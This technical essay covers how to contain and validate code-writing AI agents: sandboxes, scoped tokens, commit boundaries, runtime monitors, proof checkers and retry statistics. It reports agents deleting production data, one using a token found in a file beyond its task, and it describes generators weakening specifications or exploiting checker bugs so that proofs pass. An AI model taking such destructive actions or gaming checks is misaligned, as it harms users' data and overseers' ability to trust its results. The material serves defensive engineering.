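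Crane's customers spent a Saturday without their booking records, but Financial Express' *'AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing'* notes that Crane later confirmed the data had been recovered. Techzine's statement that recent data could not be fully recovered is therefore out of date.

Crane and Abdelwahab both seem partly right about tokens. Abdelwahab lists tokens for an account, a workspace or a project, and admits that Railway's process for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. These options limit where a token works, but Crane also wanted limits on what it can do. Of the options Abdelwahab lists, only a login system for third-party apps offers such fine-grained permissions. PocketOS used its token to manage domains, presumably for the live service. A token restricted to the production environment could have done that job, but it could probably also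 have deleted the production volume.

The written rules did not stop the agent. When Crane asked for an explanation, it listed principles it had violated and quoted one of its instructions, "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands". Read literally, this rule covers only Git commands, not requests to a storage provider, although Crane says his own project rules also applied. A broader rule might have made the deletion less likely, but it would still have been only part of the prompt. The list is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because the model generated it afterwards in response to a leading question.

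Railway's dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours before erasing them, so that users could change their minds, but its API erased them immediately. Complete mediation rules out this kind of gap, where only one of two routes to the same data has the safeguard. A week after the deletion, Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) that the API now has the same delay.

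Railway also offers agents a connection that uses short-lived tokens, stores none on disk and provides a fixed set of tools. These tools limit only what an agent can do through this connection. The PocketOS agent used a token from a file to contact the older interface directly, so Abdelwahab's claim that the connection makes it impossible for an agent "to go rogue" is too strong.

A team can also keep the token away from the agent. A small program outside the sandbox holds the token, accepts only certain requests, such as adding a domain, and attaches the token to them. The agent can then do little harm even if the token has excessive rights, provided the agent can't find a second one.

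### Checking that only the permitted part changed

Permission to edit `billing/pricing.py` covers everything in the file, including functions the developer did not ask to change. To protect them, software can parse the old and new versions, remove the requested function, `discounted_price`, from the new one, and require the rest to be identical. This check would reject a reply that adds the function but also changes the sales tax calculation next to it. It would also reject a harmless new `import` line, so the developer has to decide in advance whether to allow such lines.

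In *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation*, Fares and Herbold (2025) tested a validator of this kind on programs for industrial robot arms. They worked with AKE Technologies, a manufacturer of production systems that often adapts old robot programs to new production lines. The programs are written in RAPID, a specialised language from the robot maker ABB. The generator was Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024 that a company can run on its own hardware.

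The model had to change one argument, such as the speed, throughout a routine, insert an extra movement at a set distance from a position, or reverse a routine so that the arm travels back. The validator checked that the requested change was present, that nothing else had changed and that the code followed AKE's rules. Fares and Herbold used 1,720 routines and generated ten outputs for each. The table gives the results for English prompts as percentages of routines.

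| Task | At least one of ten outputs passed | All ten passed |
|---|---|---|
| Change an argument | 99.36 | 74.13 |
| Insert a movement | 91.97 | 39.88 |
| Reverse the routine | 83.72 | 52.85 |

Many of the errors were unrequested changes. When a position had a long name, the model sometimes altered other arguments, often the speed, to match it. When it inserted a movement, it sometimes modified the existing instruction or added unnecessary ones. Such a program may well run, so a syntax check alone would not be enough for a machine that can injure people.

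The figures count what the validator accepted, and Fares and Herbold restricted the study to the simplest routines at a company with strict coding rules, which made an exact check feasible. Fares and Herbold also acknowledge that rules for making these changes directly would be comparable to the rules for checking them. An ordinary program could replace one speed with another without a language model. They still see a role for the model because it handles unusual cases without separate rules and because small companies may lack the expertise to write such a program. In general, though, the more exactly a check describes the permitted change, the less a generator has left to do.

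### What a monitor can enforce during a run

A sandbox decides about each action as it happens, without knowing what the agent will do next. Fred Schneider analysed the limits of this approach in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). He considered monitors that watch the steps of a single run and stop the program before it breaks a rule, and he proved that they can enforce only safety properties. A safety property forbids something that is recognisable as soon as it happens and that no later step can put right. If $P$ is the set of permitted runs, then for every run $\sigma$ outside $P$,

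$$\text{some finite beginning } \tau \text{ of } \sigma \text{ has no continuation in } P.$$

"The agent never writes outside `billing/`" is a safety property, because the first forbidden write breaks the rule permanently. "The agent eventually restores every file it moved" is not a safety property, because the agent could always still restore the files later, so the monitor never has a definite violation to act on. A ten-minute deadline would let the monitor detect a violation, but stopping the agent then would not restore the files.

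A monitor that sees only one run cannot check whether the agent's messages reveal anything about the token, because that requires comparing runs with different tokens. It can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as "no network connections after reading a file that contains a credential". That rule could have stopped the PocketOS deletion if someone had marked the file as containing a credential. It would also block a lot of legitimate work, since agents often read settings and then download a package.

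Schneider's result applies to monitors that can only allow an action or stop the program. Software can enforce more policies if it has the agent work on a copy and decides later whether to apply the changes. A monitor that required working code after every step would stop an agent halfway through renaming a function, but a check at the end can accept the finished change.

### Staging copies and the commit boundary

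An agent's mistakes in a staging copy have no consequences as long as the copy is separate from the live system. Both deletions happened because the copies were not separate. The September test copy contained links to the live files, and the agent working in PocketOS's staging environment could find a token that worked in production. Other agents work directly on live systems. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to the production server and wiped a finished season.

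The commit boundary is the point at which software checks the contents of the copy and lets them take effect. Mandl and colleagues describe it as a transition between two accepted states:

$$s^- \longrightarrow B \longrightarrow G \longrightarrow s^+$$

Here $s^-$ is the last accepted state, $B$ the space in which the agent may work as it likes, $G$ the check at the exit, and $s^+$ the new accepted state. The check does not look at everything in the agent's result $y$. It looks at a chosen set of properties $\pi(y)$ and accepts the result only if they satisfy conditions $C$ that were fixed before the run:

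$$G \text{ accepts} \iff \pi(y) \models C.$$

In the billing task, $\pi(y)$ might consist of the changed paths, the test results and any new dependencies. The conditions $C$ would require that only `billing/pricing.py` has changed, all four tests pass and there are no new dependencies. Two runs can produce different code and both pass, which Mandl and colleagues consider acceptable because only the chosen properties matter to the next step. But the boundary offers no protection against differences outside those properties. If $\pi(y)$ does not include running time, a function that takes ten seconds per price can still pass.

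Fixing the conditions beforehand prevents the agent, or an impatient developer, from adjusting them to fit the result. The software also has to commit exactly what it checked. Git makes this fairly easy because it identifies each version by a hash of its contents. The software records the hash when the tests pass and accepts only that version. If somebody else has changed the main branch in the meantime, the combined version is new and has to be tested again.

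Iscan's system writes first and validates afterwards. This can be acceptable for a file that nothing else uses yet, but in a live system, other software may use the unchecked version immediately.

Some actions have effects that working on a copy cannot contain. Mandl and colleagues distinguish three cases. A database can often group changes into a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none does. When several systems are involved, a process can define a compensating step in advance, such as a refund for a payment. If an action can be neither reversed nor compensated for, such as an email to customers, the check may have to come before the action. The agent's software can queue the message and send it only after the commit.

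Railway's 48-hour delay makes it possible to undo a volume deletion. It helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time, and only if the token that deleted the volume cannot also empty the queue of pending deletions. Railway's dashboard controls other changes more strictly. It collects them and displays the differences, and nothing takes effect until the user deploys them.

### Why approval prompts wear out

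Many agents ask a person for approval before they run a command, and Mandl and colleagues list human approval among the possible exit conditions. This control is weak because people stop reading the requests. Suppose an agent asks for permission 60 times a day and one request in 1,000 is dangerous. The developer sees a dangerous request about once in 17 working days, after roughly a thousand harmless ones, and is likely to approve it out of habit. Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated this problem in 1975 when they argued that protection must be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly, a principle they called psychological acceptability.

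The approval prompt may also omit information the developer needs to judge the request. A developer asked to approve `python cleanup.py` would have had to read the script and know how Python treats junctions. The PocketOS request identified its target only by a string of letters and digits and did not indicate that the volume held production data.

Crane argues that a destructive action should require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete itself, for example by text message or by typing the name of the volume. This would work best if such requests were rare and stated the effect, such as "delete the live customer database, currently in use". A sandbox makes most confirmations unnecessary because the agent can only damage a disposable copy. The developer can then concentrate on the few decisions at the commit boundary.

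### Code that runs later with greater rights

A sandbox restricts the agent while it works, but the code the agent writes usually runs later, in a different place and with more rights. A billing server, for example, can read the customer database and write to its own disks, and it will run whatever the agent's code in `pricing.py` contains. The same can happen within minutes on a developer's computer, because build scripts, test settings and package installers contain commands that other tools run automatically, with the rights of the developer who starts them. An agent that is allowed to edit such a file can cause actions that its sandbox would have blocked.

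This kind of harm can happen without bad intent. Suppose the agent speeds up `discounted_price` by storing results in a folder that the program empties at startup. A setting determines which folder the program uses. In the sandbox, the setting points to an empty test folder, so every test passes, and the agent has changed only the permitted file. On the billing server, an old setting of the same name points to the folder with the month's invoices, so the program deletes them the first time it starts.

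The team can reduce this risk by leaving files that other tools run automatically off the permitted-path list, or by requiring a person to review changes to them. It can also apply least privilege to the finished program as well as to the agent. A function that calculates prices doesn't need to delete files, so its process can run without permission to do so. If the same process also stores invoices, someone has to separate the two tasks first, which can be a much bigger job than writing the function.

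## Validators and what their acceptance proves

Write restrictions limit what a program can damage, but a function that stays within all of them can still charge the wrong price. The validator checks the finished code for such mistakes before it reaches the commit boundary. How much its acceptance proves depends on which property it checks and for how many inputs.

### From parsers to proof checkers

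The table lists six kinds of validator, roughly from weakest to strongest. The last column gives the usual errors when someone takes acceptance to mean that the program is correct.

| Validator | What it checks | What acceptance establishes | Usual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | the text, against the language's grammar | the file is syntactically valid | false accepts |
| Type checker | how the code combines values, without running it | no operation receives the wrong type of value, if the type rules are sound | false accepts, and some false rejects |
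| Static analyser | the code, for known dangerous patterns or for one kind of error | no known pattern appears, or that kind of error cannot occur | either, depending on the design |
| Unit tests | results for chosen inputs | the program gave the expected results for those inputs | false accepts |
| Randomised property tests | a general rule, on many generated inputs | none of the generated inputs broke the rule | false accepts |
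| Proof checker | every step of a proof about all permitted inputs | the program meets its specification for all of them | false rejects when nobody finds a proof, false accepts when the specification is weak |

The order is only rough. A static analyser that checks for division by zero may cover every possible input but miss wrong prices, whereas a unit test covers one input and detects any wrong price for that input.

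If the developer declares that `discounted_price` returns a whole number, a type checker rejects the version with a single slash, because that operator always produces a fractional type in Python. But it accepts the incorrect `return price_cents - percent`. The newsletter Computer Things gives a shorter example, a "provably correct" function named `inc` that takes and returns a whole number but subtracts 1. Type checkers also reject some working programs, such as one that stores a number in a variable and later stores text in it. Type rules applied during generation have both limits.

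Static analysers that search for known patterns, such as a database query assembled from user input, miss whatever the patterns don't describe. An analyser that checks every path through the program can instead reject correct code. For example, it rejects `total / count` unless it can prove that `count` is never zero, even if no caller passes zero.

### Three passing tests and a negative price

The generator's first answer to the billing task, `return price_cents * (100 - percent) // 100`, passed the three tests for discounts of 10, 15 and 0 percent but returned minus 200 cents for a 1,000-cent item at 120 percent. The company would be paying the customer to take the item. The fourth test catches this mistake, but a function that handles 120 as a special case could still fail at 121. A property test states the rule in general:

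```python
@given(price=integers(0, 100_000), percent=integers(0, 200))
def test_price_in_range(price, percent):
    try:
        result = discounted_price(price, percent)
    except ValueError:
        return                      # refusing the discount is fine
    assert 0 <= result <= price
```

Here the Python library Hypothesis generates prices and percentages and reports any pair that breaks the rule. If a share $f$ of the inputs breaks it, $n$ independent random draws miss the mistake with probability $(1-f)^n$. Almost half of the pairs in these ranges have a percentage above 100, so if every pair is equally likely, 20 draws miss the mistake about once in a million runs. If the developer had limited the percentages to between 0 and 100, no number of draws would have found it. If a program fails on one input in a million, 10,000 draws miss the failure 99 percent of the time.

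The property test also has gaps. It accepts a function that always returns zero, and it would often accept `price_cents - percent`, which goes negative only when the price is lower than the percentage. If all pairs are equally likely, that happens about once in 1,000 draws, so 100 draws catch the error only about 10 percent of the time. Hypothesis favours small and extreme values, so it would probably do better. The unit test that checks for 900 cents after 10 percent off 1,000 rejects both functions, so it is worth using both kinds of test.

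### What Rice's theorem rules out

Checking the property for every input would be better still. If the range is small, software can try them all. Prices up to 1,000,000 cents and percentages from 0 to 100 make about 101 million combinations, which a laptop can test in minutes. But two 32-bit numbers allow $2^{64}$ combinations, which would take more than 580 years to test at a billion per second. For an unlimited range, a validator has to analyze the code instead of running it.

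Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, covers every property that concerns what a program computes, rather than how its text looks, and that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no procedure can give a correct yes or no for every program in finite time. The theorem applies to "always returns the right price" but not to "contains the word `return`", which software can check by reading the file.

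The reason is easiest to see in a strange version of the billing function:

```python
def discounted_price(price_cents, percent):
    run(other_program)              # ignore whatever it outputs
    return correct_price(price_cents, percent)
```

This function returns the right price if `other_program` finishes, and returns nothing if it runs forever. A perfect price checker could therefore tell whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that, so a perfect price checker cannot exist.

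Any automatic check of such a property therefore has at least one of three defects. It accepts some programs that lack the property, as test suites do. Or it rejects some that have it, as strict type checkers do. Or it gives no answer for some programs, which in practice means it runs out of time.

The theorem rules out only a single procedure that settles every case. As Trail of Bits writes, "we can't automatically prove every program correct". A particular program can still have a proof, and checking a finished proof is mechanical, because each step either follows from earlier ones or doesn't. This suits a probabilistic generator, which can produce a hundred wrong proofs without doing harm, since the checker rejects them, and needs to find only one that works.

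Verified programs are also in everyday use. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) mentions two well-known cases: the operating-system kernel seL4, which has a full proof for roughly 10,000 lines of C, and CompCert, a C compiler proved to preserve the meaning of the programs it translates. Lean (2026) describes SampCert, which generates the random noise that protects individuals' data in an Amazon service. SampCert has more than 12,000 lines of proof and, for one type of noise, runs over twice as fast as a common unverified library.

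### A valid proof for the wrong price

*AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for verified code, calls the three parts of a verified program the specification, the implementation and the proof. Tools differ mainly in how they obtain the proof. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus, a verifier for Rust, turn the code into logical formulas and pass these to an automatic solver. In Lean, the author guides the proof with commands called tactics.

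In Dafny, a `requires` line states what the method may assume about its inputs (a precondition), and an `ensures` line states what must hold for its result (a postcondition). Here is the billing function with a specification that sounds reasonable, since a discount should never raise a price:

```dafny
method DiscountedPrice(price: int, percent: int) returns (result: int)
  requires price >= 0 && percent >= 0
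  ensures result <= price
{
  result := price * (100 - percent) / 100;
}
```

Since neither input is negative, `price * (100 - percent)` is at most `100 * price`, so dividing by 100 and rounding down gives at most `price`. Dafny may need a hint about the multiplication, but this holds for every permitted input, including 120 percent, where the result is minus 200. The specification does not require the result to be non-negative, so the proof succeeds even though the program is wrong. A proof would also succeed for `price - percent` and for a method that always returns zero.

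If the developer adds `ensures result >= 0`, no valid proof exists, because 1,000 cents at 120 percent is a counterexample. A generator told to make the verifier succeed can either change the code to handle percentages above 100 or add `requires percent <= 100`, which makes the proof succeed with the code unchanged. Callers must then keep the percentage within that limit. Dafny checks this for callers written in Dafny, but an unverified Python program can still pass 120 and get minus 200 cents back.

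With percentages limited to the range from 0 to 100, one condition fixes the price exactly:

$$0 \le \text{price} \cdot (100 - \text{percent}) - 100 \cdot \text{result} < 100.$$

For 995 cents and 15 percent, a result of 845 gives a difference of 75, and 846 gives minus 25, so only 845 passes. The condition also rejects the subtraction and the method that returns zero. But the developer must decide how to round before writing the condition.

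### What a machine-checked proof assumes

*QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, uses "trusted computing base" to mean the parts of a system that a proof relies on but does not cover, such as the tool that checks the proof.

| Assumption | A way it could fail |
|---|---|
| Specification | it omits the rule against negative prices |
| Axioms | the proof uses an unproved statement, such as "no percentage exceeds 100" |
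| Checker | a bug makes it accept an invalid step |
| Compiler | the translation into Python changes how the division rounds |
| Environment | other code passes 120 percent, or the software that runs the program has a bug |

Proof languages let authors leave gaps while they work. In Lean, the keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that the editor shows blue double check marks beside a theorem even when a result it depends on contains a `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` exposes such gaps by listing every unproved statement the theorem relies on. The list normally contains at most three standard axioms, and a validator can reject a proof whose list contains any others.

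This check also exposes a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a mismatch between two versions of a Lean function that extracts part of a text. For a one-byte piece at an extremely large position, the function's logical definition returns an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original. A proof that combined the two results could conclude that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from that contradiction. The editor displayed its usual check marks beside a few lines that "proved" the theorem. But the proof depended on a feature that runs compiled code in the middle of a proof, and `#print axioms` lists each use of that feature as an extra axiom. Lean's developers have since fixed the mismatch.

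Bugs in the checker itself leave no such trace. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reports a fix for a bug in the kernel, the core component that checks each proof. A malicious program could use the bug to get a proof of any statement accepted, even with the strictest checking tool the manual recommends. An independently written checker, nanoda, did not have this bug, but the discoverer showed that a single proof could exploit both the kernel bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. The same reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reports that adversarial testing with AI uncovered three soundness problems, all now fixed.

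Computer Things considers prover bugs much rarer than every other way verified code goes wrong. That is probably right for proofs by people who want a true result. But the Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in its "malicious" category, along with code that deliberately tricks the checker. For such proofs, it recommends stating the theorem in a separate, trusted file. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, checks that it proves exactly the trusted statement, and replays it outside the sandbox with one or more checkers. Whoever writes the trusted file can still state the wrong theorem.

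Compilers and runtime software have caused real failures too. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the author tested lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents had written and proved in Lean. One of its main theorems states that compressing any data below one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. (Taken alone, this theorem would also hold for two functions that leave the data unchanged.) A Claude agent ran more than 105 million tests with automatically generated and altered files, a method known as fuzzing, and found no memory errors in lean-zip's own Lean code. It did find two bugs, both in parts that the proofs do not cover:

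- Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses, added 24 to a requested memory size close to the largest 64-bit number. The sum wrapped around to about 23 bytes, and the program then wrote past the end of that tiny space. A ZIP file of 156 bytes could trigger the error.
- The component that reads ZIP headers had no theorems at all. It accepted a file's claim to contain several exabytes, tried to reserve that much memory and crashed.

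*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) found that all the known problems were in the specification or in unverified components, rather than in the verified parts.

A team can shrink the trusted base but not remove it. SampCert uses a custom translator in place of the Lean compiler, so its users must trust the translator instead. CopilotVerifier, which checks generated C code, relies on the compiler Clang. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) notes that a different compiler, or even different settings, could change what the program does. The compiler proof in *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) assumes that the theorem prover is correct, that the processor follows its official description, and that the unverified linker, which joins the compiled pieces, works correctly.

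### How generated proofs fare

Generators have become fairly good at satisfying a formal specification that someone else provides. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine models thousands of specifications and asked for both code and proof. Models usually had five attempts per task and received the checker's error messages after each failure. The researchers also used a script to check for known tricks, such as `assume(false)`, which lets Dafny and Verus prove anything.

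| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The often-quoted 82 percent for Dafny pools the results of nine models, all from 2025. Current models would probably score much higher. On an older benchmark, where models are given the program and have to write only the proof, the best single result had already risen from 68 to 89 percent in about a year.

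Bursuc and colleagues then read a small random sample of the successes, five for each combination of language and source. About 9 percent had specifications that were too weak and another 15 percent had badly translated ones, so roughly a quarter of the sampled proofs proved something other than the intended property. The models gave trivial solutions because the specifications allowed them, not because the models cheated.

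Specifications can also be missing altogether. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a pipeline from Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula (2025) in which a model writes a Dafny program that software then translates into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the 1,640 programs that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for the HumanEval problems, but 94.7 percent of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For these, Dafny checked properties such as whether the program always finishes, but not whether its results were right. Only 77.4 percent of the 1,640 programs passed an extended set of tests.

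The prompt probably caused this, because its example showed a method without a postcondition, followed by sample calls with expected results. Dafny assumes such expectations hold during verification and checks them only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues also report that only 1.9 percent of accepted programs had a postcondition that mentions a separately defined specification. That figure is weaker evidence, as they acknowledge, because a postcondition such as `result == 2 * x` is meaningful without one.

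Their own pipeline, VCG, requires the reference. Of the 1,080 fully verified Rust programs it produced for one benchmark, 124 (11.5 percent) failed hidden tests. Of the 1,545 it produced for another, 229 (14.8 percent) failed. Weak specifications are a likely cause, but errors in the translation or in the tests could produce the same result. Programs that passed the tests did not always have good specifications either, since only 535 of the 1,316 that passed in the second set also passed a stricter evaluation of their preconditions and postconditions. The others may well be correct, but their proofs apparently establish something different from what the task required.

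A weak specification can look plausible. One task in *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) requires pairs of numbers with no common divisor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a specification that only requires that the two numbers not both be even, which admits 3 and 6. For another task, Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake and wrote a complicated specification that rejects correct solutions. Developers usually notice an over-strict specification because they see good programs fail, but a weak one is easier to miss because it produces a success message.

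A generator that writes the specification after seeing the code may simply describe what the code does. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested models by having them write specifications for incorrect C programs. The models produced a syntactically valid specification consistent with the requirements for only about a quarter of the programs. The incorrect program still failed verification against most of the faulty specifications. When an incorrect program passed, the cause was more often a specification that repeated the program's mistake than one that was too loose. A team can reduce this risk by finalizing the specification before any code exists and preventing the generator from editing it.

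Software can detect some weak specifications. Vempaty and colleagues used a method from the benchmark VeriContest, which runs the postcondition as a small program on known right and wrong results. For a 1,000-cent item at 10 percent off, the postcondition `result <= price` is too weak because it is true for the wrong result of 990 cents. For mathematical proofs, *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a test that replaces the statement to be proved with a meaningless placeholder. If the proof still works, its assumptions probably contradict each other, as `percent > 100` and `percent < 50` would. A theorem that had passed an earlier review even though its assumptions could not all be true prompted the test.

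### Four validators in a row

Most teams have no formal specification and combine weaker validators instead. Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Compiled AI*, use a generator once, to write a short program for a routine office task, and then run that program without the generator wherever possible. Before deployment, each program has to pass four stages:

1. Security: static analysers look for dangerous patterns such as leaked passwords or commands assembled from user input.
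2. Syntax: software parses the code, checks its types and applies style rules.
3. Execution: the program runs on sample inputs in a sandbox.
4. Accuracy: software compares the program's outputs with known correct answers.

Running the security stage first keeps code with known dangerous patterns from being executed, even in the sandbox.

Trooskens and colleagues tested the pipeline on 400 tasks, each of which required the program to choose the right function and fill in its parameters. Every program passed the syntax and execution stages, but the accuracy stage rejected 16 (4 percent) because they returned wrong values. A team that had stopped after the third stage would have deployed those 16 programs.

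Trooskens and colleagues report that the remaining 384 programs worked with 100 percent reliability. This seems to follow largely from the setup, because the programs had to match the known answers to pass. The result doesn't show how they would handle new inputs. In a separate test, the check for unsafe code caught 15 of 20 vulnerable programs and flagged none of the 20 harmless ones. With so few harmless programs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17 percent. The five misses matter more, because no later stage checks for security holes.

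The published pseudocode has a gap that other teams could easily copy. When a program fails a stage, the generator writes a new one and the loop moves on to the next stage. A program rewritten after failing the execution stage would never go through the security check, and one rewritten after failing the accuracy stage would not be checked at all. The pseudocode may be simplified, since the experiment did count the 16 programs as failures. A safe version restarts at the first stage after every change.

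### When a validator gives no answer

A validator can also time out, crash or run out of memory. The surrounding software then either fails open, treating the missing verdict as acceptance, or fails closed, treating it as rejection. The speculative setting in AGDECODE fails open because it lets a token through when the solver reaches its time limit.

Software often fails open by accident:

```python
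failures = run_tests("pricing.py", seconds=60)
if not failures:
    commit("pricing.py")
```

If `run_tests` returns an empty list when the tests crash or run out of time, the software commits untested code. It is safer to require positive evidence, such as a report that all four expected tests ran and passed.

Trooskens and colleagues print an example program that decides whether an insurer pays for a drug. It denies payment by default, so a patient who meets none of the listed criteria gets no approval. But the check that sends suspicious blood-sugar values to a person runs only if a value is present, so a case with a missing value skips that review.

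Which choice costs less depends on what is at stake. Let $w$ be the share of undecided programs that are wrong, $L$ the damage from committing a wrong one and $D$ the cost of holding back a right one. Failing closed is cheaper on average if

$$w \cdot L > (1 - w) \cdot D.$$

If one in ten of the programs a validator can't decide on is wrong, rejecting them all (failing closed) is better when accepting a wrong program does more than nine times as much harm as delaying a correct one. This is usually true for code that handles money or customer data. A style check can reasonably fail open, accepting the programs it can't decide on. For an urgent repair, where the delay itself does harm, a person can make the decision.

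The share $w$ is probably higher among programs that time out than among programs in general, because a function with an endless loop always times out. If the software fails open, a generator can also, by chance or under an attacker's influence, get bad code accepted by writing something too complicated to check in time.

A timeout doesn't prove that the code is wrong. A test that needs 61 seconds fails a 60-second limit, and a solver may run out of time just before it finds a proof. The software should therefore record "undecided" separately from "rejected". A rejected function needs different code, but an undecided one may only need more time or a simpler proof. If the generator receives the same error message in both cases, it may rewrite a correct function.

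Time limits can make a deterministic validator unpredictable, since the same proof may succeed on an idle server and time out on a busy one. Dafny and Verus can limit the solver's work instead of its running time, so the result depends much less on the machine's load.

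## Retrying until a validator accepts

When a validator rejects a program, the simplest response is to ask the generator for another. Generators sample their output, so the next program may be better, and a team with enough money can ask a hundred times and keep the first that passes. This works well with a proof checker and a good specification, because almost no wrong program gets through. But tests let some wrong programs through, so each extra attempt increases the chance of accepting one.

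### The share of accepted programs that are right

For a given task, let $p$ be the share of the generator's programs that are right. The false-accept rate $a$ is the share of wrong programs that the validator accepts, and the false-reject rate $b$ is the share of right programs that it rejects. Suppose $a$ is 5 percent, $b$ is 2 percent and the generator is right 30 percent of the time. Of 1,000 programs, 300 are right, and the validator accepts 294 of them. The other 700 are wrong, and it accepts 35 of those. So 294 of the 329 accepted programs are right, or 89 percent. In general,

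$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b) + (1-p)\,a}.$$

On a task that the generator gets right only 1 percent of the time, most of the programs the same validator accepts are wrong. Of 10,000 programs, it accepts 98 of the 100 right ones and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only 98 of the 593 accepted programs, about 17 percent, are right. The validator's error rates have not changed, but there are now so many wrong programs that the few it accepts outnumber the right ones. Doctors face the same problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease.

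A single attempt at the hard task passes with probability $r = 0.0593$, so at least one of 50 attempts passes with probability $1 - (1 - 0.0593)^{50}$, or about 95 percent. The loop nearly always ends with an accepted program, but that program is wrong about five times out of six.

More independent attempts do not improve the 17 percent. Each attempt has a 0.98 percent chance of producing a right program that passes and a 4.95 percent chance of producing a wrong one that passes, and these chances are the same on the fiftieth attempt as on the first. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the general result. If $q$ is the share of accepted programs that are right, the probability of ending with a right program after $N$ attempts is

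$$S_N = q\,\bigl(1 - (1 - r)^N\bigr).$$

Extra attempts raise only the second factor, the chance of getting any accepted program. In the example, $S_N$ is 16 percent after 50 attempts and cannot exceed 17 percent.

The formula assumes that the attempts don't influence each other. A repair loop breaks this assumption because it returns error messages to the generator. The messages may raise $p$ from one attempt to the next, but they also reveal what the tests check, so $a$ may rise too.

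### Why late acceptances are less reliable

A team usually runs the same retry loop on many tasks. Across those tasks, programs accepted after many attempts are more likely to be wrong than programs accepted after a few. The generator finishes most easy tasks within a few attempts, so the remaining tasks are mostly hard ones, where a larger share of accepted programs are wrong.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes this with a simple model, using rates measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. A task counts as easy if the generator solves it in at least half of its attempts. About 58 percent of tasks were easy, with an average success rate of 87 percent, and the rest were hard, with an average of 13 percent. The tests accepted every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. For 1,000 tasks, these rates give the following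 rounded figures.

| Attempt | Tasks still open | Right programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Share of accepted programs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 559 | 110 | 84% |
| 2 | 331 | 85 | 61 | 58% |
| 3 | 184 | 28 | 39 | 42% |
| 4 | 117 | 16 | 25 | 38% |

A version of `discounted_price` that passes on the fourth attempt therefore deserves more suspicion than one that passes on the first, even though both pass the same tests.

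Tasks still vary widely in difficulty for current agents. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten agents on 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests drawn from the histories of open-source projects. On average, an agent completed a chain in 51 percent of attempts. If all chains were equally hard, an agent would complete more than 99 percent of them at least once in eight attempts. The actual figure was 71 percent, and all ten agents failed 16 percent of the chains on the first attempt.

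### Weak generators and weak tests

Stroebl and colleagues measured how often real tests accept wrong programs, using HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks for which other researchers had written much larger sets of tests. They used the original tests as the validator and the larger sets to check whether the accepted programs were correct. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. The models ranged from early ones such as CodeGen and Vicuna to Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, the strongest in the study.

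On both benchmarks, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose almost linearly as models got weaker. For several weak models, an accepted program was less likely to be right than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so no number of retries would let those models match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy.

One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A CodeGen program returned them with everything after the decimal point cut off, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Tasks with poor tests like these account for most of the effect. Fewer than 90 percent of accepted programs were correct on 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks in the analysis.

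All of these models are old, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The ceiling applies regardless of the model's age, because it follows from the formula whenever $a$ is above zero. Stroebl and colleagues left out tasks whose original tests rejected a program that passed the larger set, so their validator had no false rejects.

### How many attempts are worth making

Suppose an accepted right program is worth 1 and an accepted wrong program costs $c$. Another attempt pays off on average only if $q$, the share of right programs among those accepted on that attempt, satisfies

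$$q > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, $q$ has to exceed 80 percent. On a single task with a known success rate, $q$ is the same for every attempt, so the team should either keep trying until a program passes, as when $q$ is 89 percent, or not start, as when it is 17 percent. Across mixed tasks, $q$ falls with each attempt, so the team should eventually stop. With the figures in the table, the last worthwhile attempt is the second if $c$ is 1 and the first if $c$ is 2. If $c$ is 10, even the first attempt does more harm than good.

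Stroebl and colleagues also calculated the best number of attempts from real programs. They put the 200 programs for each HumanEval task in random order, took the first that passed within a given number of attempts, and repeated this 1,000 times. A task without a passing program counted as zero. At a cost of 4, the best number was five or fewer for all four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. The calculation leaves out the cost of the attempts themselves, and including it would lower the number further.

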